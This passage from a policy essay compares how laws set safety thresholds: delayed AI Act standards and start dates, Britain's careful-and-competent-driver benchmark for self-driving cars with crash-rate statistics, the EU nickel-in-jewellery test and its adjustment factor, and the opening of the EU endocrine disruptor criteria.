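CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard gave no presumption of conformity until then, three years and five months after the original request.

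EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and controls its work on AI systems. It helps providers comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires them to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", which is a considerable exaggeration. The company with the hiring software could follow the standard perfectly and still not know whether 93% is accurate enough. The other standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

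In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that would speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more say in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### The start date that depended on standards

By late 2025 it was clear that most of the standards would not be ready by August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on "the availability of standards or other support tools", a form of conditional commencement. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were available, or on a backstop date if it never did.

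| | Annex III systems (such as hiring software) | Annex I systems (such as AI in medical devices) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act as passed in 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Six months after confirmation, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after confirmation, or 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Regulation 2026/1744 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

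The Commission argued that companies and public authorities would face much higher costs if they had to comply without standards or guidance. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises the reactions. SMEunited, the small-business association, supported linking the rules' start date to the availability of standards because its members needed standards and official guidance before the rules applied. Two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. But CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed dates, and the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about any delay.

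In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament and the Council fixed the start dates at the Commission's backstop dates, so the conditional start could only have brought the duties forward. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the tools were available, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 September, three months earlier than they now will. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to Annex III systems. Most of the standards were unfinished in October 2026, so legislators probably gave up little by dropping the condition.

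In return, companies got a date they could plan for. Under the Commission's version, they would have had to wait for an announcement and might then have had only six months to comply. They would also have had to guess what the Commission would accept as "other support tools", since it could perhaps have started the compliance period with guidelines alone.

Recital 40 justifies the new dates by citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, but none of the recitals discusses the conditional start. Recital 40 also says the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time", to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays.

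If the start date had depended entirely on standards, companies could also have postponed their own duties by working slowly on them. Many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them. There is no evidence that anybody delayed the work for this reason, but a backstop or a fixed date removes the incentive.

Neither version guaranteed that the standards would exist. If there is still no standard for accuracy on 2 December 2027, Article 15 will apply to hiring software anyway. The EU's 1994 law on nickel in jewellery went further by tying its start to a test method.

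The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". Parliament and the Council then chose a different option for the start date. As Niestadt points out, EU guidance calls for an assessment when the Commission has alternatives to choose from. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. An impact assessment could have compared these savings with the harm to people whom inaccurate systems turn down for jobs in the meantime.

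### What the delay changed

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for Annex III systems. The European Union's official text records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, though the European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. For eight months, companies had to either pay for compliance work without standards or count on the EU to change the date in time.

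The start date for the high-risk requirements moved back 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later start does not change.

Raposo's criticism is a little unfair to the regulation as a whole. The regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI whose only purpose is convenience or efficiency, and it moved machinery to a separate law. Some companies will therefore escape the Act's high-risk duties altogether. But Raposo is right about the systems that remain. The company with the hiring software still has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the regulation postponed the deadline without defining that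 level.

The delay also gives companies another 16 months to release systems that can avoid the duties. Under Article 111, as amended by Regulation 2026/1744, the duties apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date can keep selling the same model with no additional obligations. A company could therefore engage in regulatory arbitrage by launching its hiring software in November 2027 and selling it unchanged for years.

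This strategy has limits. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and few companies want to sell software that they can never improve. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as a "significant" change. If the company retrains its software on newer job applications and the accuracy rises from 93% to 96%, it is unclear whether the design has changed at all.

The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems after selling them. The duties for hiring software begin three months later. The regulation sets no deadline for the standards. The Commission can include one in its request to CEN and CENELEC, as it has done twice, but both are independent organisations.

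### A code of practice instead of a standard

As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing, so the lack of such standards is not due to delays by those bodies. Under the AI Act, providers of these models would be presumed to comply if they followed harmonised standards. Since there are none, the Commission points providers to the voluntary code of practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to a standard.

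According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying EU law uniformly. Providers can still rely on a code to show how they comply if it has passed an official assessment of its adequacy.

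A provider that has to assess whether its model could help with cyberattacks can follow the relevant part of the code exactly and offer that work as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still decide that the assessment was not good enough. In practice, the Office would probably be reluctant to punish a company for following a code that the Commission itself recommends. If the code were a harmonised standard, the law would presume that the provider had met the duties the standard covered, and the AI Office would need a reason to set that presumption aside.

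The code's one clear advantage is that it was ready in July 2025, shortly before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. If the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the first standard took as long as EN 18286, it would arrive in June 2030. By then, models would probably have saturated any benchmarks it named. The committee would do better to standardise how companies choose and run their tests, although this would again leave open what result is good enough.

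## Britain's safety threshold for self-driving vehicles

Britain judges the safety of self-driving vehicles by comparison with human drivers, whereas the EU asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk AI systems. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* aims for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". It does not define such a driver or explain how to compare one with a machine. It leaves that to a Statement of Safety Principles, which the government was still preparing in late 2026.

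### No Statement, no authorisation

The Secretary of State for Transport must authorise a self-driving vehicle before anyone can use it on British roads without a person monitoring it. The vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, legally and "safely", which the Act defines as travelling to an acceptably safe standard. In judging this, the minister must have particular regard to the Statement.

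The comparison with careful and competent drivers is therefore one of two aims that the Statement must pursue, and not quite the test that a vehicle has to pass. The other aim is that road safety in Great Britain should be better with the vehicles than without them.

The minister writes the Statement after consulting organisations that represent the industry and road users or promote road safety. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version. Later versions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a future government could change the principles with much less scrutiny. It would still have to keep the same two aims.

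The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until the Statement is in force. This is a form of conditional commencement, but it delays a permission, whereas the European Commission's abandoned proposal for high-risk AI would have delayed a duty. Manufacturers lose sales if the Statement is late, so they have reason to want it finished. However, the condition is only that a Statement exists, and it can consist entirely of general principles, with no method of measurement.

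In January 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, recommended that the government publish a safety standard, because the people they consulted could not agree on one. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government collected evidence in the summer of 2025. On 17 June 2026, more than four years after the recommendation, it published a draft Statement in the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Comments were due by 9 September, according to the press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

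By early December, the government did not appear to have laid a final version before Parliament. In a summary of the 2025 evidence, published with the draft, the Department for Transport says it expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027, more than three years after the Act.

Driverless taxis could arrive sooner, under separate permits. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), companies were testing vehicles in October and aimed to carry passengers by the end of the year. They need a government permit and the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

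### Ten principles without a pass mark

The draft sets the standard at safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, the lower of the two levels the Act mentions. Its ten principles, none of which specifies a number, include obeying traffic laws, staying in control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and operating only within the limits of the vehicle's design.

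The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one mainly because British trials will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results for some years. Official statistics also miss some collisions, and problems at some police forces have made local figures unreliable. The minister also has to decide before vehicles are on the road, but collision figures are available only afterwards.

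The department proposes to assess behaviour instead. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the driving examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles. They will use it first for pilot schemes and probably later for authorisation. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise standard for automated lane-keeping systems. This standard would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

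All this assumes that vehicles that drive like careful people will be as safe as careful people. A driving test makes a similar assumption about learners, which mostly holds because a person who can handle a busy roundabout will usually also recognise a child in fancy dress. Software may not generalise this way. Some people who gave evidence in 2025 warned that self-driving vehicles vary less than people do and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations. A test of ordinary driving could easily miss such a fault, and every vehicle running the software would have it.

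### Careful drivers are missing from the statistics

Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, which would be a useful check on that assumption. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk or using a phone, but to calculate a rate for everybody else, a researcher would also need to know how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Suppose drivers in a city cover a billion miles a year and have 4,000 crashes, or 4.0 per million miles. Impaired or distracted drivers account for 1,200 of the crashes, which leaves 2,800 for careful drivers. If the impaired and distracted drivers covered 5% of the miles, the careful drivers' rate is 2.9 per million. If they covered 20%, it is 3.5. A self-driving fleet with 3.2 crashes per million miles would fail the first benchmark and pass the second.

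Waymo, the American robotaxi company, acknowledges this gap. It publishes comparisons with all drivers in the areas where it operates, and explains that mileage figures for unimpaired, attentive drivers are not readily available because nobody is in that state all the time. In other research, Waymo compares its software's collision avoidance with that of a model driver who is sober and watching the road.

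This approach needs no mileage data, but someone has to decide how quickly the model driver reacts. One suggestion in the British evidence was to require vehicles to react in under 1.6 seconds, which respondents described as the time courts consider reasonable for a person. Comparing reactions also reveals little about how often each driver gets into dangerous situations.

### 275 million miles without a death

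Deaths matter most, and they are much less likely than minor crashes to go unrecorded. But they are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its record proves much. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that distance using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

At that rate, the chance of a death in any one mile is 0.0000000109, so the chance of completing a mile without one is R = 0.9999999891. The chance of completing n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, n has to be large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

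Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

The death-free distance required also grows as the benchmark gets stricter. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. Removing all these crashes would cut the death rate to about 0.51 per 100 million miles and raise the required distance to about 590 million miles. These figures overstate the change, because some crashes involve more than one factor and the calculation still counts the miles driven by the drunk, distracted and tired drivers. But they give an idea of how much harder it is to prove equivalence with careful drivers than with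 average ones.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is probably no more deadly than human drivers. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the fleet's true rate equaled the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that several estimates in the billions of miles rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million figure does not depend on the bell curve.

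Deaths take too long to count, so testers can get faster results from more common events such as injuries. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that benchmark by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury. However, people often don't report minor injuries and collisions, while companies that run driverless cars report nearly all of them, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

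In 2016 Kalra and Paddock argued that test-driving before release could not prove that self-driving vehicles were safe in terms of deaths. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and at millions of miles a week it must have passed 275 million since. But it drove most of those miles carrying paying customers, so they don't help a regulator who has to decide before release. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result.

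Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that the calculation also assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware. Strictly speaking, a tester would have to start counting again after every update that affected how the car drives.

### What an American comparison can settle

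*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, is the best recent independent comparison of driverless and human crash rates. It compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo cars in four cities from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive.

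The researchers had to correct for uneven reporting. Around half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but self-driving companies had to report incidents as small as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

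The result depends on those judgements, though a gap this large would probably remain even if some of them were wrong. Teoh and colleagues consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow. They could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

The study bears most directly on the British Act's aim of better road safety overall. If each driverless mile replaced a mile by an average driver, the four cities would have had fewer crashes. The study is much weaker evidence on whether the cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers, because the human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was only 35% below the human average. Careful drivers there are safer than Waymo's cars if they crash more than 35% less often than average, but the study cannot show whether they do.

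The figures would also count for little under the draft Statement. Its tenth principle requires any comparison with human drivers to reflect similar places and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. American averages meet neither condition. The London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex road network. A British study could solve the location problem, but it would still lack data on how many miles careful drivers travel.

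### The case for words, and the case against

A threshold written in words doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. As algorithms improve, a limit on training compute can miss the models it was meant to catch, but careful driving means much the same whether a car uses cameras or lasers. The standard also stays fixed as self-driving cars improve, unlike the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models. Some people who gave evidence in 2025 saw a fixed standard as a weakness and wanted the government to reassess it regularly.

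The public is also supposed to understand the phrase "careful and competent driver", and the evidence that it does is mixed. The Department for Transport commissioned six public workshops, where participants could readily describe how such a driver behaves. They moderately supported the phrase as a benchmark, and supported it more once they learned that it meant better than average. But they often found it somewhat ambiguous without further explanation. A draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same phrase, so the wording could at least spare manufacturers from meeting different standards in different countries.

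The main objection is that a manufacturer and a regulator can read the phrase differently. A driverless car might follow a cyclist at 10 miles per hour for half a mile because every gap in the oncoming traffic is slightly too short for its software. The manufacturer might call that careful, while an examiner might call it incompetent. Such disputes are likely, since the London committee heard about risks from hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres.

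An earlier government consultation had proposed "competent and careful" as the standard; 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Many asked what it meant, and the 80 responses to the Department for Transport in 2025 did not settle the question. Some respondents thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired, while others thought it a realistic balance between safety and early deployment. A small number argued that it could not be defined objectively, and some of them noted that the courts have never fixed an absolute standard for careless driving by humans. Several industry respondents considered comparisons with human drivers unnecessary, because the UN regulation would already require manufacturers to set out structured evidence that their vehicles are safe.

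The department rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one or shown how to measure it. That is a weak reason, since the department acknowledges in its own paper that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. Its better argument is that a stricter standard could delay vehicles that are already safer than the average driver. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology association, supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation".

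The government has yet to consult on the details of the authorisation process, which would have to supply a measuring instrument. For now, a manufacturer can design a vehicle around the ten principles, but it cannot work out how slowly the vehicle could react, or how much it could hesitate behind a cyclist, before the minister would refuse to authorise it.

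## Nickel in jewellery: a limit that waited for its test

Britain's self-driving law holds back a permission until a document exists. Similarly, in 1994 the EU limited how much nickel jewellery may release onto the skin, but postponed the restriction until there was a European method for measuring the release. The method took five years, and objects could pass the first version of the test while releasing up to ten times as much nickel as the law seemed to allow.

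Nickel is the most common cause of contact allergy in Europe. Sweat dissolves a little nickel from metal worn against the skin, and enough of it can make a person allergic. After that, smaller amounts cause a rash. *Risk of sensitisation of humans to nickel by piercing post assemblies* (2003), a report by the British laboratory LGC for the European Commission, estimates that nickel allergy affects at least 10% of European women and 1% of men. Most of them became allergic after ear piercing.

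### No test, no law

The European Parliament and Council (1994) adopted Directive 94/27/EC on 30 June 1994. Its main limit applied to products meant for "direct and prolonged contact with the skin", such as earrings, watch straps and zips, which could release no more than 0.5 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of nickel per square centimetre per week. Coated products had to stay within the limit for at least two years of normal use. For posts worn in a new piercing while the wound healed, the Directive limited nickel content instead of release, to less than 0.05% of the post's mass.

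No European test existed for any of this, and legislators knew it. According to a recital, the test methods should exist before the Directive takes effect. Article 2 therefore gave member states six months to pass national laws, starting when the Commission published the standards for "all the test methods" in the Official Journal. The ban would apply to manufacturers and importers six months later, and to shops a year after that.

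The law set no final date by which the nickel limits had to apply, so they would never have taken effect if the standards body CEN had not finished its work on nickel. The Commission's rejected plan for high-risk AI did include such a date.

Because of the word "all", the limit on nickel in posts could not start until CEN had finished three standards, one for the nickel content of posts, one for nickel release and one for simulating wear on coated items. Laboratories already had a well-established technique for measuring the nickel content of an alloy, so the limit on posts could probably have started much sooner.

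### Seven years to full force

CEN published the release test, *Reference test method for release of nickel from products* (1998), on 17 November 1998, according to its catalogue. The European Commission listed all three standards eight months later in its *Commission Communication* (1999), and the limit's deadlines ran from that listing. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department calculated the remaining dates for the territory's exporters in *Commercial Information Circular No. 132/99* (1999).

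| Step | Date | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Commission lists the test methods | 20 July 1999 | 5 years |
| Deadline for national laws | 20 January 2000 | 5½ years |
| Ban on manufacture and import | 20 July 2000 | 6 years |
| Ban on sale, except for some older stock | 20 July 2001 | 7 years |

If the tests had been ready in June 1994, the bans would have taken effect in mid-1995 and mid-1996 under the same clause. The condition therefore delayed protection by five years. Nickel allergy tends to last, so a teenager who developed it from cheap earrings in 1997 gained much less from a ban in 2000 than one who had not yet had her ears pierced.

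How much this mattered depended on where people lived. Denmark has regulated nickel since 1990, and *The EU Nickel Directive revisited* (Thyssen, Uter and colleagues, 2011) reports that it used the same limit of 0.5 micrograms. A second member state was planning its own rules when the Directive passed. Sweden, which joined the EU in 1995, restricted nickel in ear-piercing materials in 1990 or 1991 (sources differ on the year). In countries without such rules, shops could keep selling high-nickel jewellery.

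Denmark's experience suggests that a country could regulate nickel release without waiting for a European standard. The EU had another reason to want one, because the Directive was also meant to prevent trade barriers. If an Italian manufacturer and a Danish inspector test the same bracelet differently, they can easily disagree about whether it is legal. But national rules continued to differ during the delay, so the trade problem also remained unsolved.

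The wait gave companies a year's notice of the first ban, with a known test, but not complete certainty. As the January 2000 deadline approached, the trade publication Eyewear Intelligence reported that it was still unclear how the Directive applied to spectacle frames. Britain missed the deadline by five months, making *The Dangerous Substances and Preparations (Nickel) (Safety) Regulations 2000* (2000) on 21 June. The first ban had still not taken effect, but according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), British officials had already written to the Commission to support another country's request for a review of the Directive, and the Commission had agreed to one.

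The Directive also left "prolonged" contact undefined, and this took much longer to resolve than the missing test. The Commission asked the EU's chemicals agency (ECHA) for an interpretation in February 2011, and an expert group endorsed one in April 2014. ECHA's *Draft guideline on articles intended to come into direct and prolonged contact* (2017) explains that contact is prolonged if it may last more than 10 minutes on three occasions within two weeks, or more than 30 minutes once. Contact with an electronic cigarette therefore counts as prolonged, because people are almost certain to hold one for more than 10 minutes at a time. The interpretation has some clinical support. In *Nickel allergy in a Danish population* (2017), a questionnaire for patients of one hospital, 21.4% reported dermatitis within 10 minutes of contact with metal.

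### A week in artificial sweat

CEN's *Reference test method for release of nickel from all post assemblies* (2023) describes the current version of the release test, EN 1811. A technician cleans the object and uses wax or lacquer to cover any parts that do not touch the skin. The object then lies undisturbed for a week in artificial sweat, a solution made with salt, lactic acid and urea. A laboratory instrument measures how much nickel has dissolved. Dividing that amount by the exposed area gives the release rate.

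Suppose the exposed part of an earring has an area of 2 square centimetres and the sweat contains 1.4 micrograms of nickel after the week. The release rate is 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 micrograms per square centimetre per week, 40% above the legal limit. If the earring has a nickel-free coating, the laboratory first simulates two years of wear in a separate procedure.

Artificial sweat is apparently a fairly good proxy for skin. CEN reports that high and low test results correspond closely with allergic people's reactions to the same metals in clinical tests. That is less reassuring about intermediate results, which are the ones that cause disputes about a limit.

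### Multiply by 0.1

Under the 1998 version of EN 1811, the laboratory multiplied the measured 0.7 by an "adjustment factor" of 0.1 before comparing it with the limit, so the earring's official release rate was 0.07 and it passed easily. A measured rate of 5.0 became exactly 0.5 and also passed. Martin Heels notes in *Testing for nickel in footwear and leathergoods*, an article for the testing company SATRA, that people who read the test reports may never have known about the factor.

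The European Commission's *Standardisation Mandate Addressed to CEN for Revision of Methods of Analysis* (2007) explains that the factor was meant to compensate for inaccuracies, including the different results laboratories could get for the same object. The test had come from research and nobody had standardised it before, so CEN expected to revise it early.

Some allowance was fair, since a manufacturer should not lose a legal product because one laboratory measured badly. But multiplying by 0.1 allows for the possibility that a laboratory could overstate the release tenfold, and it also passes products that actually release five or eight times the limit. Thyssen and colleagues point out that some allergic people react to less than 0.5 micrograms. The written limit was already too high for them, and the test raised it much further in practice.

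The factor soon affected a second limit. The Directive limited the nickel content of new piercing posts, but content had turned out to be a poor proxy for release. The rule excluded even the stainless steel used in surgical implants, which can be 15% nickel, although much of that nickel stays in the metal. LGC found that finished steel wires and commercial steel posts released too little nickel for its instruments to measure, and recommended a limit on release instead. Because blood plasma drew about twice as much nickel from steel as artificial sweat did, LGC lowered the usual release limit from 0.5 to 0.2 for posts.

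*Commission Directive 2004/96/EC* (2004) adopted that figure for all piercing posts, including those in healed piercings, from September 2005. But a recital kept the test's adjustment factor for the time being, so a post could pass with a measured release of almost 2.0. The adjustment loosened the limit by a factor of ten, which more than offset the factor of two and a half by which LGC had tightened it to account for blood plasma.

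The same recital invited CEN to reduce or remove the factor. The Commission did not send CEN a formal mandate, M/414, until June 2007, and it allowed three years for the revision once CEN had submitted a work programme. The new version is dated 2011, and CEN withdrew the old one in March 2013, according to Heels. The correction had by then remained in place for more than 12 years after the first ban date, although everyone had expected to revise it early.

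### From "no decision" to 0.88

The 2011 version dropped the factor and allowed for inaccuracy with bands around the limit. Intertek's *EU REACH* (2016), a bulletin from another testing company, lists them. For most products, a result below 0.28 was a pass, one above 0.88 was a fail, and anything in between was "no decision". For piercing posts, that range was 0.11 to 0.35.

The final draft of a later amendment, CEN's *Reference test method for release of nickel from all post assemblies* (2015), puts the measurement uncertainty at 46%. Adding 46% to 0.5 gives only 0.73, so the bands must include a further margin. They fit a standard statistical rule, in which the uncertainty is multiplied by 1.645 to give 95% confidence in one direction:

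1 + 1.645 × 0.46 = 1.757

0.5 × 1.757 = 0.88 and 0.5 ÷ 1.757 = 0.28

The same calculation with 0.2 gives the 0.35 and 0.11 for posts. A product in the top band almost certainly exceeds the limit, and one in the bottom band almost certainly does not. The bands accurately describe what the test can establish, but they are not much use to an importer whose earrings measure 0.7. The calculation also suggests that the original factor was far too generous. The 2011 version needed an allowance of 1.76 to be confident of a failure, while the 1998 version had allowed 10. Laboratories may have been less consistent in the 1990s, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

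CEN removed the middle band in 2015 by counting every result in it as a pass. It could instead have counted them all as fails. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, an earring that truly releases 0.8 will pass more often than not with the line at 0.88. With the line at 0.28, an earring that truly releases 0.4, and so complies with the law, would usually fail. CEN had to accept one of these mistakes and chose the one that favours manufacturers. British prosecutors made a similar choice for breath tests, but their margin is a seventh of the limit, compared with about three-quarters for nickel.

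The visible part of an earring measured at 0.7 has therefore gone from a pass to "no decision" and back to a pass, although its legal limit never changed. The post, which goes through the ear, has gone from a pass to a fail at the same reading.

| Version of EN 1811 | Highest passing result for most products | 0.7 on the visible part | 0.7 on the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 5.0 | Pass, as 0.07 | Pass from September 2005; before that, no release limit for new piercings |
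| 2011 | Just under 0.28 | No decision | Fail |
| 2015 amendment | Just under 0.88 | Pass | Fail |
| 2023 | 0.88 | Pass | Fail |

The 2023 version made a result of exactly 0.88 a pass. Hohenstein's *EU Releases New Standard For Nickel EN 1811:2023* (2023), also from a testing company, describes a more important change in how laboratories calculate the area of products with internal surfaces. If the earring is hollow and a laboratory now counts 1.5 square centimetres instead of 2, the same 1.4 micrograms of nickel gives a release rate of 0.93, and the earring fails. Hohenstein advises companies to retest products that came close to the limit under the old rules. The European Commission's *Commission Communication* (2023) added the new version to its official list that December.

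When CEN revised EN 1811 in 2011, it moved spectacle frames and sunglasses into a new standard that kept the 1998 technical requirements, presumably including the factor of 0.1. A watch strap and a pair of glasses made of the same alloy could then get opposite results. CEN issued a new edition of the spectacle standard in 2015, but the Commission kept the old one on its list until December 2023.

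### Fewer allergies, but plenty of nickel

Nickel allergy has become less common since the law took effect, especially among young women. *Prevalence of nickel allergy in Europe following the EU Nickel Directive*, by Ahlström, Thyssen and colleagues, reviews 46 studies published between 2005 and 2016. Ten were of the general population and 36 were of dermatitis patients who had had patch tests, in which a doctor applies nickel to the skin and looks for a reaction. *Management of Patients with Nickel Hypersensitivity Undergoing Patent Foramen Ovale Closure*, a medical review, summarises their comparisons. Among women aged 18 to 35, the share with nickel allergy fell from 19.8% before the Directive to 11.4% after it. Among female dermatitis patients aged 17 or under, it fell from 29.2% to 14.3%.

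These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes, such as doctors referring different patients for testing, could account for part of the fall. A decline in ear piercing is an unlikely explanation, at least in Sweden. *Self-reported Nickel Allergy among Schoolchildren* found that 18.2% of the Swedish children surveyed had pierced ears in 1996 and 25.6% in 2006. Yet nickel allergy among Swedish adolescents fell from 9.9% in 2000–2004 to 7.5% in 2011–2013.

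Comparisons between countries also suggest that the years of waiting did harm. *Prevalence of contact allergy to metals in the European general population* reports that, in a random sample of 3,119 people from five countries, nickel allergy ranged from 8.3% in Sweden to 18.5% in Portugal. The study attributes Sweden's low figure to its early regulation, though five countries are too few to rule out other differences between them.

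It is harder to tell whether removing the adjustment factor helped. According to *Allergens Responsible for Contact Allergy in Children From 2010 to 2024*, the share of patch-tested Danish children with nickel allergy fell from 9.7% in 2003–2011 to 7.0% in 2012–2016, around the time laboratories switched to the stricter test. But many of the allergic children tested in 2012 would have developed the allergy while the old test was still in use, and Danish rates had been falling since the 1990s.

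Many products still break the rules. *Contact Allergy*, a review of public health research, cites a 2014 German survey in which 26 of 160 piercing posts released more than 0.35 micrograms. Between 2% and 5.9% of other parts released more than 0.88. The test's thresholds are more lenient than the legal limits, so the share of products above the legal limits must be at least as high. A single survey cannot show whether compliance has improved. Danish patients in the 2017 questionnaire still named earrings as the leading cause of their dermatitis.

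### Who decided how strict the law was

Parliament and the Council set the main limit at 0.5 in 1994, and it remains in ECHA's *Annex XVII to REACH*, the current EU chemicals rules. Since then, the highest test result that clearly passed has gone from 5.0 to 0.28 and then to 0.88, because CEN revised a technical document that most people have to buy to read. In practice, CEN had far more influence than the legislature over which earrings were legal.

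The Commission shares the responsibility. It listed the 1998 test, endorsed the factor of 0.1 in its 2004 directive and then waited nearly three years to order the revision. In the mandate, it asked CEN to invite consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses to take part "as appropriate", but it did not specify how large the new allowance should be or who should get the benefit of the doubt.

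It takes chemists to estimate that a test is accurate to within 46%, but a legislature needs no chemistry to decide whether an earring measured at 0.7 should stay on sale. That decision is a choice between the interests of the manufacturer and those of the wearer. The British Parliament made such a choice for drink-driving when it provided that only the lower of two breath readings counts. The Nickel Directive has no rule for borderline results, so CEN had to write one.

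## Endocrine disruptors: a missed deadline to define a legal category

The EU held back its nickel limits until there was a test, but it restricted endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that harm health by interfering with hormones, in pesticides and biocides before anyone had settled how to identify them. It gave the European Commission a deadline for writing the criteria and supplied rough interim ones. The final criteria took effect more than four years late, after Sweden had sued the Commission and won.

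### A ban without a definition

Hormones control growth, reproduction and much else. A chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen can reduce fertility, and one that blocks thyroid hormones can impair a baby's brain development before birth.

Regulation No 1107/2009 covers pesticides used on plants, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2012) covers biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison. Both require EU approval for a product's active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest or microbe. The EU generally refuses approval if the substance has endocrine-disrupting properties that may harm people. It can make an exception for a pesticide if exposure is negligible, or for a biocide if, for instance, the substance is essential for controlling a serious danger to health.

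*ED assessment of biocides* (van der Linden, 2019) calls the approach "hazard based", meaning that a substance's properties usually decide whether it is banned, whatever dose people receive. The nickel limit needed a way to measure a quantity, but the missing instrument for this ban was a set of criteria for making a yes-or-no decision on each substance.

The biocides regulation required the Commission to adopt delegated acts specifying the criteria "no later than 13 December 2013", less than 19 months after the regulation was adopted. The pesticides regulation required the Commission only to present draft criteria to a committee of national officials by 14 December 2013, and set no deadline for adopting them.

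### Interim criteria from other hazards

Both regulations contained the same interim criteria, based on the EU's existing classification of chemicals, which puts substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction in category 1A (known), 1B (presumed) or 2 (suspected). A substance that belonged in category 2 for both cancer and reproduction automatically counted as an endocrine disruptor. One that belonged in category 2 for reproduction and was toxic to endocrine organs, such as the thyroid, "may be considered" an endocrine disruptor, so regulators had some discretion.

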